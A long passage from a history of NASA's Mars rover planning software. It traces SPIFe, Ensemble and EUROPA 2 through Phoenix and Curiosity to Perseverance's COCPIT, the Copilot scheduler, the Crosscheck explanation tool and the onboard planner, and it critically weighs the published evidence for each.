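*Scheduling and Planning Interface for Exploration (SPIFe)* (Aghevli, Bencomo and McCurdy, 2011) describes a later version in which a panel called the Plan Advisor collected the warnings. For common faults, a menu on the activity offered ready-made repairs. Users could undo and redo many steps, so they could try several arrangements and return to the original without the saved copy that MAPGEN's users had needed.

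The Plan Advisor also let users waive a violation and record the reason, which SPIFe stored with the plan. Staff on the earlier rovers had handled waivers outside MAPGEN. According to the 2011 paper, which gives no counts, users judged many violations acceptable, occasionally as one-time exceptions but more often because the model or the constraints were wrong or incomplete. If MAPGEN's model had similar mistakes, MAPGEN would sometimes have rejected arrangements that the rover could have carried out safely, and the TAP had no way to override it.

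In return, the new design gave up MAPGEN's guarantee that a plan satisfied its timing rules after every edit. A SPIFe user could arrive at the approval meeting with violations still in the plan, which somebody had to repair or waive under the same deadline. A long list of known false warnings also makes a real one easier to miss. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two designs on the same requests, so the evidence for SPIFe comes from what users of the older tools had asked for and from its designers' own tests.

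### Turning the planner into a service

Ensemble used Eclipse, an open-source framework for building applications from plug-ins, which are components that programmers can add or leave out. All the plug-ins worked on the same plan data, so Ensemble did not need a synchronizer like MAPGEN's. Users could therefore change a constraint while arranging activities, without going back to an earlier program and exporting the plan again. The design also meant that programmers usually found faulty connections between plug-ins when they compiled the code, before anyone tried to use it.

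EUROPA 2 ran as a separate server that other programs could call over a network. Those programs could add, change or delete activities and constraints, check whether the plan was consistent, get a list of violations, or request a repair. They could also turn flight rules on and off, and set whether EUROPA 2 should enforce the rules or only report violations, an option MAPGEN did not have.

On Deep Space 1, the planner was at the centre of the system and called on the spacecraft's other software for specialised calculations, such as how long an engine burn should last. In Ensemble, the mission's application called the planner when needed. Aghevli and colleagues argued in 2006 that this change made the planner easier for a mission to approve, because the mission could remove it later without taking the rest of the application apart.

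Making the planner easy to call also led to unplanned uses. Phoenix's tool had a "to do list" where scientists collected activities they meant to propose. After building it, the developers realised that EUROPA 2 could calculate the earliest time each listed activity could start, given everything else in the plan.

Because the missions shared code, a change made for one could break another's software. The developers set up automatic tests that rebuilt and checked every affected application after each change, and kept anything specific to one spacecraft out of the shared parts.

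### Generating the rover model from the activity dictionary

MAPGEN's handwritten rover model had often disagreed with the mission's Activity Dictionary, and the Ensemble team had two ways to avoid this.

One was to have no model of the spacecraft. Given only each activity's name, start and end, and the timing constraints that people have entered, EUROPA 2 can still find timing conflicts, calculate permitted ranges for a constrained move and suggest repairs. It cannot detect that two activities need the same instrument, so another program has to check that.

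The other way was to have software write the model from the dictionary. The team analysed MAPGEN's model and found that it used only a few kinds of rule. Most stated what equipment, such as the arm, an activity needed to itself, or what condition it required or produced. Deploying the arm, for example, leaves it extended, and an activity that uses a tool on the arm may need it extended first. The team designed a small language for such rules and a program that turned them into a model for EUROPA 2.

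The dictionary for Spirit and Opportunity did not contain this information, because nobody had thought to include it. So for a test, the team described the rovers in the new language, generated a model and ran EUROPA 2 with it on archived mission plans. Aghevli and colleagues call the test a success but report no figures. The team then persuaded the Curiosity mission to build the necessary fields into its dictionary from the start, years before landing.

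The generated model contained redundancies that made the planner do extra work. EUROPA 2 still responded significantly faster with it than the original EUROPA had with the handwritten model, and the team put off tidying it up. The generated model was fast enough, but the comparison does not isolate its effect on speed, because the planner and the way other programs called it had also changed.

According to Tech Briefs, the people who maintained Curiosity's dictionary could also change an activity's definition, settings or use of resources without waiting for programmers to alter and reinstall the planning software. Planners also gained a single description to check. But a wrong heating time in the dictionary would now reach every tool that used it, and comparing the tools would no longer reveal the error.

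### Phoenix, 2008

Phoenix was a stationary lander that dug into the soil and ice of Mars's northern plains. NASA Planetary Data System records show that it landed on 25 May 2008 and worked for 152 sols, until 2 November. Its team planned with the Phoenix Science Interface (PSI), an Ensemble application that combined SPIFe with Maestro, JPL's tool for browsing images and choosing targets.

The Phoenix mission did not at first intend to include EUROPA 2. It had a tight budget and schedule, its managers saw automated planning as a risk, and JPL's validation program, APCore, already did some of the same work. Meanwhile, the Ensemble team was developing the EUROPA 2 server for Curiosity. The team could then demonstrate the server inside PSI with little extra effort, and the mission eventually accepted it. Phoenix used the version with no spacecraft model. EUROPA 2 checked and repaired timing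 constraints, APCore modelled the collection and transfer of data, and another JPL program calculated power and temperature.

Phoenix adopted the planner after the mission had given it a small job that other software did not do well. In 2006 the developers concluded from this that missions will accept more capable automation in steps as their trust grows. They wrote before Phoenix had launched, and one low-cost adoption is limited evidence for that conclusion.

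Accounts differ on which planner Phoenix used. A JPL history of planning tools states that PSI used APGEN's scheduler and does not mention EUROPA for that mission, while the Ames developers say EUROPA 2 made the timing repairs. Ensemble was connected to both programs, so both accounts may be correct, with each centre describing its own contribution.

NASA's *Ensemble Planning Tool Used by Phoenix Science Team* gives the most specific report of PSI in use. The robotic arm team asked for an extra observation, and within seconds the Science Plan Integrator, who assembled the plan, added it, positioned it and checked it against the resource model. Later the integrator looked at the temperature graph and moved the observation until after the instrument had warmed up and its temperature had settled.

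NASA presented this as a significant improvement on the start of the Spirit and Opportunity mission, but it is a single episode that the tool's own institution chose to publicise. It is also weak evidence about automated planning, because a person decided where the observation should go both times and the tool helped mainly by showing the consequences quickly.

According to the 2011 paper, the Spirit and Opportunity mission also used SPIFe, although NASA had called Phoenix the first flight project to use SPIFe's timeline. The rover mission may have adopted SPIFe after Phoenix did. According to JPL's history, MAPGEN served for "the majority of the mission", which would fit a change of tool before Opportunity's mission ended in 2018.

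Ames also adapted SPIFe for planning on the International Space Station. John Bresina of the MAPGEN team worked on a mixed-initiative scheduling system for LADEE, a NASA orbiter that studied the Moon's thin atmosphere and dust in 2013 and 2014. Scheduling was difficult mainly because many scientific constraints depended on points in the orbit whose predicted times kept changing.

### What was planned for Curiosity and what its team used

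Curiosity would need more from its planner than Phoenix did, because it could drive and carried more complicated instruments. In 2006 the Ensemble team delivered a prototype with most of PSI's functions and a larger role for EUROPA 2. The planner would find and repair violations of flight rules as well as timing constraints, and work out when the rover's computer should be awake, as MAPGEN did.

Aghevli and colleagues expected Curiosity to launch in 2009. It launched in late 2011 and landed in August 2012, six years after the prototype. Its team used MSLICE, short for Mars Science Laboratory InterfaCE. According to *MSLICE Science Activity Planner for the Mars Science Laboratory Mission*, a brief from before the landing, users could search the mission's data, view the rover's route on images taken from orbit, and develop, model and validate activities. JPL's history calls PSI an early form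 of MSLICE, so PSI's interface and general approach did carry over to Curiosity's mission.

It is less certain that the automatic repair planned for Curiosity was used. The 2011 paper, written shortly before Curiosity's launch, names EUROPA as the engine that fixed timing violations on Phoenix, but for Curiosity it mentions only the decision to use SPIFe. Smith wrote in 2012 that missions had adopted systems similar to MAPGEN for Phoenix and Curiosity, but did not describe how much those systems automated.

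*Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016), a JPL study of how Curiosity's team spent its time, gives the best description of the planning work. Before the daily shift, a "supratactical" team, which works between the long-term strategy and the daily deadline, looks about a week ahead and prepares a skeleton plan for each sol, with the communication passes, the main objectives and limits on energy, time and data. By 2009, the earlier rovers' staff were using spreadsheets to do much the same job.

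On the day, scientists and engineers build fragments of the plan separately. The Science Planner merges the fragments with the skeleton, and everybody reviews the result at the Science Operations Working Group meeting, which has kept its name from the earlier rovers. If the plan breaks a limit on time, energy or data, the team reduces or removes activities. The groups then adjust their fragments, the Science Planner merges them again, and a second meeting approves the plan.

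In this account, people place the activities and decide how to repair the plan. The account describes the day meeting by meeting, so a Science Planner could have used an automatic command to adjust a few start times between meetings. But it contains no sign of EUROPA 2 repairing flight-rule violations across the plan, the larger role intended in 2006. Judging by the published evidence, Curiosity's team planned mostly by hand and used software to check their work.

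At first, planning took 16 hours in two shifts. By the first campaign in the study, in late 2014, the team needed a single 10-hour shift, and by the next two campaigns it needed 9.5 hours. Gaines and colleagues attribute the reduction to both the team's experience and new ground tools, but do not separate their effects.

### How much of Curiosity's time the team could use

In *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations*, Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2017) measured how much more Curiosity could have done, which nobody had measured for the rovers planned with MAPGEN. They went through three campaigns sol by sol, using activity plans, staff reports and data from the rover. The rover team explored an area of rock in two of them, Pahrump Hills and Marias Pass, and was mainly travelling in the third, Artist's Drive.

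| | Pahrump Hills | Artist's Drive | Marias Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in sols | 19 | 24 | 24 |
| Planning shifts | 9 | 20 | 16 |
| Shifts in restricted periods | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Sols with significant work towards the campaign's goals | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| Sols spent on unexpected extra drives | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Estimated extra hours of activity possible | 72 | 62 | 69 |

The last row is an estimate of how much longer the rover could have worked, using leftover energy and time when its computer was awake with nothing productive to do. For Pahrump Hills it is nearly four hours a sol. Unlike the solar-powered Spirit and Opportunity, Curiosity gets its electricity from a nuclear generator, and energy did not limit the team in these campaigns.

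Much of the loss came from the mismatch between the team's working hours and the rover's day. After the first three months, Curiosity's team worked during the day on Earth, as the earlier rovers' team had. When the rover's afternoon data reached Earth late in the working day, the team planned the next morning, after the rover had already started another sol. The rover could not drive on that sol, because the team would then have been planning from pictures of a place the rover had left. The mission calls these restricted sols, and they made up 41 per cent of the total.

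Planning several sols at once was also less productive. On average, the team scheduled 635 minutes of computer time per sol in one-sol plans, 557 in two-sol plans and 541 in three-sol plans. Predicted energy use per sol was 7 per cent lower in two-sol plans and 11 per cent lower in three-sol plans. Gaines and colleagues attributed this to the limited amount of activity that people can develop and check in a shift. Several of the staff they interviewed said the work of producing commands was a main reason the rover's resources went unused.

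A better activity planner could have recovered only part of this time. The command sequences are written and checked after the team approves the activity plan, and a planner on Earth cannot make data arrive sooner. Some of the idle time was also deliberate. The team added a margin to each block of activities in case one ran long, and then a fixed period for shutting down anything still running, so the rover waited if the activities finished as predicted.

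The study covers 67 sols out of more than 1,300. The researchers picked campaigns with a lot of driving and remote observation and left out those built around drilling and analysing samples, which can use much more energy. Several of the researchers had worked in rover operations and were starting a project to develop more productive methods, so they had a reason to look for unused capacity. The estimate of spare hours also assumes that the team could have found time to plan activities for them. The studies did not evaluate MSLICE, so they cannot show whether it did better or worse than MAPGEN would have.

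Of the three campaigns, Pahrump Hills had the smallest share of productive sols, yet staff generally found it the most satisfying. Gaines and colleagues think this was because the team had a good long-term plan and explored in two stages, surveying the whole area before choosing where to look closely. That gave the scientists time to think about what they had found.

For the 2016 report, the researchers also interviewed thirteen scientists and engineers for 45 to 90 minutes each. Some wanted easier ways to build the scientists' plan fragments and more accurate predictions of energy and time. Others asked for a better connection between the activity-planning tool and the one that the rover's drivers used, which suggests that Ensemble had not yet met its aim of bringing the whole process into one application four years after the landing. Another suggestion was to let the rover add activities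 to its own plan when it had time and energy left over.

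## Perseverance's ground scheduler and its explanations

When Perseverance landed in Jezero Crater on 18 February 2021, its team had new planning tools that divided up the work MAPGEN had done. People lay out each sol's activities in COCPIT, a web application where the whole team can edit the plan at once. COCPIT sends the plan to Copilot, an automatic scheduler, which works out when each activity can start and when the rover has to be awake and warm. If Copilot can't fit an activity in, the planner can follow a link to Crosscheck, which shows how Copilot built the schedule and which constraints kept the activity out.

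JPL built Copilot and Crosscheck, and developed COCPIT with NASA Ames. COCPIT grew out of Playbook, a tool the SPIFe group at Ames made for astronauts' schedules. One of its programmers was Bob Kanefsky, who had worked on MAPGEN. As with MAPGEN, most publications about these tools come from the people who made them.

### One plan that everybody edits

*COCPIT*, a paper by the tool's developers, Deliz, Connell and colleagues, reports that earlier Mars teams shared screens, asked each other aloud for changes, and merged several copies of a plan by hand, which took time and caused mistakes. In COCPIT, one person's edit appears on everyone else's screen. The pandemic made this more important than the designers had expected. Earlier teams had worked together at JPL for about the first 90 sols, but most of Perseverance's team had to work remotely from the start.

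People pick their role from a menu, and that role determines what they can change. The software doesn't check that they hold the role, because many of them do several jobs. Instrument specialists set the details of their own activities, such as a camera's filters and targets. A smaller group of "power users" adds blocks of activities to the plan and changes their timing. In the first half of a shift, people from every team often edit at once. When they have finished, a power user locks the plan so that nobody can change it after the final review.

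The blocks come from a library of ready-made components, such as the set of pictures that a rover takes after a drive. Planners can move a group of activities within the sol, but they can't reorder the activities inside it without making a special copy. The rover's drivers, however, can take a snapshot of their part of the plan into their own tools and rearrange it there, and COCPIT then merges their changes into the main plan. On Curiosity, some staff had asked for a better connection between the planning tools and the drivers' tools.

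In COCPIT, planners can pin a block to an exact Mars time, or they can give it a range and say what has to happen before it. A range can refer to the Sun as well as the clock. For example, pictures might have to end at least an hour before sunset. COCPIT checks the ranges with a network of time constraints, as MAPGEN did, but displays a warning instead of moving anything. For example, if somebody lengthens a drive so much that the pictures after it no longer fit before the afternoon communication pass, the warning appears on the timeline at once.

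### How Copilot builds a schedule

JPL staff described Copilot's method in two papers before the landing. *Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) focuses on how planners would use it, and *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) gives the algorithms.

Copilot starts with a list of activities. For each one it has a predicted duration, the energy and data involved, the permitted start times, and any equipment that the activity needs to itself, such as the arm. An activity may also depend on another one finishing first, or on the rover being in a particular state, such as having its drill stowed. Copilot then works as follows:

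1. Put the activities in order of priority and take the first.
2. For each of its constraints separately, find the stretches of time in which that constraint would hold for the activity's whole duration. Agrawal and colleagues call these valid intervals.
3. Keep only the times that satisfy every constraint. If there are none, the activity fails.
4. Among the remaining times, look for a start that leaves room for the necessary heating and for the rover to be awake, without using too much power. If there is none, the activity fails.
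5. Fix the activity at that time, along with its heating and waking period, and go on to the next activity.

Copilot goes through the list once and never moves or removes anything it has placed, so the order is very important. Suppose that activity A can run at any time from 10:00 to 14:00, activity B can run only at 10:00, and both need the arm. If A comes first, Copilot puts it at 10:00, because it uses the earliest permitted time unless somebody has given a preferred one. B then cannot be scheduled, although both would have fitted if A had been placed later. MAPGEN could have shifted A to make room.

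To reduce such failures, Copilot adjusts the priorities before it settles on a schedule. Its developers use a "squeaky wheel" approach. In the general method of that name, a program builds a schedule, raises the priority of whatever it handled badly, and builds another. In the example, B would move ahead of A and both would fit.

Priorities therefore mainly control the order in which Copilot places activities, whereas in MAPGEN scientists used them to show which observations they valued most. The team has already decided what to cut by the time a planner enters activities, and Agrawal and colleagues treat every activity entered as mandatory.

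#### Sleep, heat and power

The fourth step covers matters that MAPGEN left partly to a separate simulation. Perseverance's nuclear generator produces electricity constantly, but the rover uses more than the generator supplies whenever its computer is on, even when otherwise idle. The battery therefore charges only while the rover sleeps. Each activity uses energy and also reduces charging time by keeping the rover awake.

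Copilot places the sleep periods itself. Each period of sleep or waking must last a minimum time so that the rover does not keep switching on and off. If the gap between two activities is too short for the minimum sleep, the rover must stay awake through it.

Some activities also need heaters to warm a mechanism beforehand and keep it warm. Warming takes longer in the cold, so the same drive can need much more heating early in the morning than at noon. The team may limit when a heater can run, so the scheduler can be unable to place an activity at an otherwise acceptable start time because its heating would have to begin too early.

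Throughout the plan, the battery's charge must stay above a minimum and the rover's power draw must stay below a maximum. Copilot can check both as it goes because everything it has already placed has a fixed time. MAPGEN could not do this with its flexible plans.

#### Why it does not backtrack

Copilot does not reconsider its choices, though a scheduler on a modern computer easily could, because its main algorithm also had to run on Perseverance and the mission wanted the ground team to get used to the same behaviour. The rover's processor executes 200 to 300 million instructions a second, against more than 300 billion for a 2016 desktop chip, and the scheduler gets only part of the rover's capacity. Agrawal and colleagues conservatively estimated that a single run on the rover would take 60 seconds, and backtracking would have made it considerably longer.

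#### Simulating a sol that does not go to plan

Activities on Mars often take more or less time than predicted, so a schedule that seems workable in advance may fail during the sol. Copilot can simulate these variations. According to *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021), it predicts how the rover's own scheduler will treat a plan and tunes that scheduler's settings. Agrawal and colleagues also mention a display that combines many simulated runs and shows how often each activity failed, overlapped another, or switched order with another.

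The mission later relied less on this idea. In *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, a retrospective by the systems engineers, Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) write that they first meant to simulate a "multiverse" of possible sols and guard against the bad ones. They now simulate the likeliest sol in detail and deal with real problems as they arise. They found that ordinary operating habits had already ruled out most of the possibilities. For instance, the team uses most cameras only in daylight and does not drive blind at midnight. The simulation runs a copy of the rover's flight software on Earth and still depends on predictions of temperature and battery charge.

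### When an activity does not fit

Planners consider every activity mandatory, so they want to know why one is missing. To explain this, Crosscheck finds the earliest point in Copilot's run at which the activity would have failed, then the smallest set of constraints that conflict there.

Yelamanchili and colleagues describe the following failure, though the times here are invented. A scientist wants a ten-minute picture that starts between 15:25 and 15:45. The picture may not overlap a communication pass that runs from 15:30 to 15:50. Copilot places the pass first, then six other activities. It considers the picture eighth and can't schedule it, because every allowed start time would make it overlap the pass.

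Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with the picture moved up the list. The scheduler still can't fit the picture in when it is fourth, behind the pass and two other activities, or when it is second, behind only the pass. It fits when it is first, so the pass must be the activity in conflict with it. Halving the list each time took three runs, while trying every place in turn could have taken seven.

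This shortcut works because Copilot never moves what it has placed, so each extra activity placed ahead of the picture usually leaves less room for the picture. The exception is when an activity needs another one to prepare the rover first. Crosscheck ignores such a requirement until every activity that could meet it is in the trial plan, because otherwise it might identify the wrong step as the cause.

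It then compares the picture's constraints at that step:

| Constraint | Permitted start times |
|---|---|
| Scientist's time window | 15:25 to 15:45 |
| No overlap with the pass | Up to 15:20, or from 15:50 |
| Both together | None |

Each constraint alone leaves some times open, so Crosscheck tries them in pairs and reports the pair that has no time in common. If every pair had worked, it would have tried groups of three. With seven kinds of constraint there are at most 127 combinations to test, which a computer on Earth can do easily. Agrawal and colleagues say that with realistic plans, the largest conflicting set had three constraints.

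The planner now has to choose what to relax. The mission agrees the pass in advance with the orbiters' operators, and the overlap rule protects the communication, so the time window is the constraint to relax. If the scientist accepts a start as late as 16:00, Copilot can put the picture at 15:50. Crosscheck can't determine whether the scientist chose 15:45 because of the light or just picked a round number, so the planner has to ask.

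Widening the window may also expose a new problem. An activity later in Copilot's list could already occupy the time after the pass, or the battery might be too low by then. The planner would find out from the next run.

#### Energy conflicts

Energy shortages are harder to attribute to one activity, because everything earlier in the sol has contributed. Crosscheck lists the energy each activity has used up to a chosen moment, largest first. In one sample plan, heating the wheels' mechanisms for a drive had used about 232 watt-hours by 08:50, heating the arm about 162, and the next item, heating the mast, only 19. A planner reading this list would see that moving the drive to a warmer hour might free more energy than deleting several pictures.

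The list can mislead, however. If the battery was full at noon, the morning's activities cannot have caused a shortage at 16:00, but the 2020 version still listed them. Its developers planned to correct this.

#### How good the explanations are

Three conflicting constraints are much easier to read than the hundreds that could appear in one of MAPGEN's conflicts, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Crosscheck counts kinds of constraint and checks them against activities whose times are already fixed. MAPGEN's conflicts involved activities that could still move, so its explanations had to include whatever held each one in place. Crosscheck identifies only the blocking activity, so if a drive blocks an arm measurement, the planner has to look up the drive to learn why it is scheduled at that hour.

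Before the landing, science planners tested the tools every week by building plans, running Copilot and diagnosing the failures. Agrawal and colleagues report that in most cases the users could tell what to change from Crosscheck's short notes alone. Some of its terms, such as "valid intervals", meant little to people without a background in scheduling, and users needed to know that Copilot worked in order of priority to understand the whole display. The paper does not give the number of participants or the number of failures they solved. The sessions were probably easier than a real shift with a deadline.

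### From exact times to ranges

The 2020 papers describe Copilot as the tool that would schedule Perseverance's activities from landing onwards. Its role was smaller at first. As of March 2021, it scheduled the rover's waking, sleeping and preheating for daily operations, according to the status report by Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues.

People decided the rest, including which activities to plan and when to start them. Deliz and colleagues say that at the start of the mission, planners pinned every block to an exact time. Copilot checked that the times obeyed its restrictions, added the heating and the computer's waking periods, and left out any block whose time did not work. This was close to the role MAPGEN had ended up with by 2009.

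COCPIT has supported time ranges since the landing, and the team used them in some plans before they became the normal method. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) explains that the developers built the feature up slowly. In constraint-based planning, people give ranges and conditions instead of exact times. The mission formally adopted this method on 25 August 2023, according to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Waldram, 2025), a talk in the same JPL series on how the mission introduced the system. The onboard planner took over the final scheduling six weeks later.

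Since then, the schedule Copilot returns has been a forecast. The planners use it to check that everything fits, but the rover works out its own times on Mars. Connell and colleagues say these can differ greatly from the ground version, so the ground team later makes a copy of each plan with the times the rover actually used. By January 2025, the mission had planned this way 257 times, going back to fixed schedules only while the Sun blocked communication with Mars and during an update to the rover's software. According to *Trusted AI on Mars*, a later conference abstract, Perseverance revises its schedule 16 times a day on average.

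The team on Earth still chooses the activities, their settings and their constraints. Before the change, JPL told the scientists that they would still control when the rover was allowed to do their activities, and that the software would only adjust the times within those limits.

### The five-hour target

According to Hazelrig and colleagues, Perseverance's managers decided in 2018 that the mission needed a five-hour planning process at landing, compared with 16 hours at Curiosity's landing, because otherwise it could not collect its planned rock samples and do the rest of its science. A shorter process also lets the team wait for more of the rover's data before starting.

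The tools were far from ready for this. Four months before the landing, packaging the commands for transmission took more than two hours each time. By the landing, the team had automated the checks for about 60 of roughly 800 flight rules and mostly checked the others by hand. Hazelrig and colleagues partly blame the decision to design everything around the future onboard planner and to "solve the hard problems first". The ordinary work of running a rover wasn't easy either, and the team wrote much of the software for it from scratch.

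By March 2025, planning took 6.5 hours on average according to Waldram, and under six for single-sol plans according to Hazelrig and colleagues. The two figures may be consistent, since plans for several sols take longer. Both averages were below the seven hours that Curiosity's process took by 2020, but neither had reached the target.

How much Copilot contributed to the improvement is unknown. Hazelrig and colleagues say the process had become an hour shorter since the onboard planner came into use, but in the same period the staff gained experience and the developers kept improving the other tools. Describing an activity with ranges and conditions also takes more thought than typing a start time, so some of the automation had to make up for the extra work.

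The mission had prepared for the new method to be slower. Planners could take ten hours on the first day if the causes looked like one-off problems. If single-sol plans then stayed at 8 to 8.5 hours for several shifts in a row, the managers would consider going back to fixed schedules. They also proposed a rough measure of "role pain", which multiplied the complexity of each workaround by the time it took and summed the results for each job. The slides include no measurements of it.

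### Asking people for constraints

Hazelrig and colleagues found that the interface had to match how operators already thought. Users knew what they wanted, but "the trick is to get them to be upfront about it". An experienced planner may schedule a picture for 13:00 because the light is good, the drive will be over and the mast will be free. The timeline shows only the time, but a scheduler that can move the picture also needs the reasons.

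Curiosity's tool also has features for entering constraints, but its team uses them only occasionally. On Perseverance, constraints were available early, so operators could practise using them while still setting times by hand, and the developers had several chances to improve the interface. Before the full switch to the new scheduler in 2023, more than 150 staff took a seven-session course. For about six months afterwards, a specialist in the scheduler joined the shifts to help, until other engineers took over the job.

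Some early designs were too cautious. When planners group activities from several teams, the software has to give the group a single time window. It originally used only the time that all the teams' windows had in common, to respect every team's limits. If one team allowed 11:00 to 13:00 and another 12:30 to 15:00, for example, the group's window would be 12:30 to 13:00. Users thought this was far too strict, and the teams accepted a looser rule that the engineers expected to work 99 per cent of the time.

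Heating caused a different problem. If a mechanism is colder than expected, warming it takes longer and the activity starts later, sometimes so late that it no longer fits its window and the rover drops it. Operators worked around this by adding a dummy activity that made the rover wake and start heating early. The engineers thought it would be very difficult to teach everybody when to do this, so they had the software add extra heating automatically to activities at risk.

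Operators also had to get used to a scheduler that does not optimize its plans. Experienced staff expected it to group activities to save heating or waking time, and were surprised when it did not. Hazelrig and colleagues tell users to expect that, nine times out of ten, an activity will start as early as they have allowed, even if that wastes energy. They also built a ground tool that adjusts the times to save energy within the limits users have set.

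This brings back a difficulty that MAPGEN's users had with preferences. COCPIT lets human planners give a preferred start time within a window, and Copilot's algorithm can use it. But Waldram lists preferred times among the onboard planner's features that the mission has not enabled and does not intend to enable, because they were not worth testing. A scientist who wants a reading as near noon as possible but would accept 10:00 will probably get 10:00. Human planners can narrow the window, as MAPGEN's users did, but the reading may then be left out on a busy sol.

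Connell and colleagues similarly left out some of the more complex conditions that the rover's software can handle, because operators under a deadline would have had too much to think about. They say that getting agreement on the new process and earning people's trust was often harder than writing the software. To help with both, the first constraint-based plans included automatic constraints that kept activities in order and limited how far they could move.

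Waldram says that operators trusted the system once they were used to constraints, the developers had checked the ground model, and the mission was saving time and energy. This is plausible, and the team's continued use of the system supports it, but Waldram helped to introduce the system and the talks contain no survey of operators. Hazelrig and colleagues are less positive. They say that unfamiliar failures can shake experienced operators' confidence, partly because the software hides some of its allowances for the hardware, so the rover sometimes appears to break the laws of physics. In 2025 the mission was still using three power models that did not agree.

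### How operators overrule Copilot

Deliz and colleagues describe how operators edit and pin Copilot's schedules. When a schedule comes back to COCPIT, the operators check it. If they don't like it, they change the plan or its constraints and run Copilot again. They can pin any block by shrinking its window to a single start time, and they can replace the predicted duration of some activities with their own.

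Operators cannot make Copilot accept a time that breaks one of its restrictions, because it will leave the activity out. They have to change a restriction or find a way around it, such as the dummy activity. Hazelrig and colleagues describe a manual override from the months before their talk. The mission had just started to allow pictures from the zoom camera in Perseverance's SuperCam instrument again, within certain windows around communication passes. Updating the automation would take another month or two, so operators set the windows by hand in the meantime.

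None of these sources reports how often operators do any of this. Waldram reports that the rover carried out 7,810 activities from the 257 plans, but not how many had pinned times or were adjusted by hand, so it is hard to tell how much the team relies on Copilot's choices. A low number of overrides could mean that operators like its schedules, or that they have learned to write constraints that leave it few options.

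Since October 2023, operators have also had to make any overrides in advance. Once the plan reaches Mars, nobody can inspect the final schedule before the rover acts on it, so the team has to express everything it cares about in the constraints.

### Five sols in the operations rooms

*Soft Skills for Hard Missions* (Chan, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to outside evidence about how Perseverance's team plans. Five researchers watched the team for five sols, about two years after the landing. Working in pairs, they wrote down what people in certain key roles said to others about planning decisions, in both the daily planning and the longer-term planning next door. They recorded 1,085 exchanges or other behaviours from about 45 people.

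The researchers discarded about 500 of these as irrelevant and gave each of the remaining 585 a single label. They agreed on the labels by working through about a tenth of the material together. Three of them then labelled the rest independently, meeting regularly to settle disagreements. They ended up with 19 kinds of behaviour in four groups. The largest group, at about 39 per cent, was keeping people focused on the deadline and narrowing down the options. Helping scientists and engineers understand each other made up about 23 per cent, and attending to people's feelings and filling gaps in their knowledge made up roughly a fifth each.

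Chan and colleagues do not mention Copilot or Crosscheck by name and did not measure how anybody used them, but several of the behaviours they describe overlap with what the tools do. People reminded each other of the constraints on an activity and asked for confirmation that somebody had made a change correctly. They also explained how particular instruments, ground tools and algorithms worked, which suggests that operators still learned about the software partly from colleagues. The study gives no separate figures for these behaviours, so it is unclear how common they were.

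The researchers came from California State University, Northridge, and JPL. Basak Ramaswamy of JPL had also worked on COCPIT and on the display of simulated schedules for Copilot. The team used earlier interviews with Curiosity's staff to choose which roles to follow, so it was more likely to see the coordinating behaviour it was looking for. Five sols is also a short time, and the rover may not have had much trouble during them.

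*Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021), an earlier study in the same field, bears more directly on Copilot. It examined Mars operations to inform the design of autonomous planners, and found that scientists and engineers form their intentions gradually, over many rounds of discussion. Constraint-based planning requires them to write those intentions down by the end of the shift. COCPIT's shared editing probably helps, because people can change a constraint as soon as the discussion changes their minds. It is not known whether the move to ranges has made those discussions longer or shorter, because the researchers observed the team in about early 2023, months before the mission made the change.

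## Perseverance's onboard planner and other recent automation

On 5 October 2023, Perseverance began scheduling its own activities on Mars. Its onboard planner now sets their start times and changes them during the sol, so Copilot's schedule has become a forecast. The mission calls the whole system, including the ground tools, Simple Planner.

Earlier rover missions had evaluated onboard scheduling but rejected it. Hazelrig and colleagues report that in 2007 the Spirit and Opportunity mission considered AEGIS, which picks targets for a rover's instruments, and an onboard scheduler called CASPER, but approved only AEGIS. Curiosity's designers also considered an onboard scheduler and left it out. CASPER ran for more than 12 years on the Earth Observing One satellite, but a rover's day is harder to predict than a satellite's.

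### Why fixed times waste part of the sol

Until October 2023, a master sequence set when the rover woke up, started heating and began each activity. As on Curiosity, planners overestimated how long activities would take and then added a margin. Curiosity's activities took 28 per cent less time than planned on average, according to *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024), a paper on how JPL tested the onboard planner.

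Overestimates can also keep activities out of a plan. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) gives an example from Curiosity's sol 1170, when the predicted battery charge was too low. The team dropped plans to empty a sample from one instrument and cut back the weather measurements. They had to rely on the prediction because nobody on Earth could know how much charge the rover would really have.

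Connell and colleagues show a sample master sequence with three activities. Remote science starts at about 11:55, a drive at 13:13, and the pictures after the drive at 15:20. The rover shuts down at 15:59. If the science takes the predicted 53 minutes, the rover waits 25 minutes before driving.

Now suppose the science takes 45 minutes, the drive 100 and the pictures 25 (these durations are invented). The table compares the two methods, leaving out the short gaps a real rover needs between activities.

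| | Master sequence | Onboard planner |
|---|---|---|
| Remote science | 11:55 to 12:40 | 11:55 to 12:40 |
| Drive | 13:13 to 14:53 | 12:40 to 14:20 |
| Pictures after the drive | 15:20 to 15:45 | 14:20 to 14:45 |
| Rover goes to sleep | 15:59 | 14:45 |

With the onboard planner, the rover finishes the same work 74 minutes earlier. It can use that time to sleep and charge its battery, drive further, or make another observation. The gain depends on the wheels being warm by 12:40, so the heating has to start earlier too.

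If the science runs long instead, the master sequence cuts it off at about 13:06. The onboard planner can let it continue and start the drive later, because spare time is shared across the whole sol rather than reserved for one activity.

### What people send to the rover

The team sends a plan file instead of the master sequence, with the same priorities, time ranges and predictions that Copilot uses. Each activity is still a command sequence that people have written and checked, but the rover chooses when to run it.

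Each activity is either mandatory or optional. The rover does an optional activity only if there is enough time and energy left. The developers also planned to have the rover check the space left for data, but they dropped this check because its benefit was too small.

Activities can also depend on each other, and the wording of a dependency makes a large difference. Suppose that a weather reading must come after some pictures, and the rover has to leave out the pictures because the drive before them ran long:

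- If the reading requires the pictures to have *finished*, the rover leaves out the reading too.
- If it requires them to have *finished or not been scheduled*, the reading goes ahead.
- If it requires them to have *completed with success*, the reading is lost, as it also would be if the pictures started and failed.

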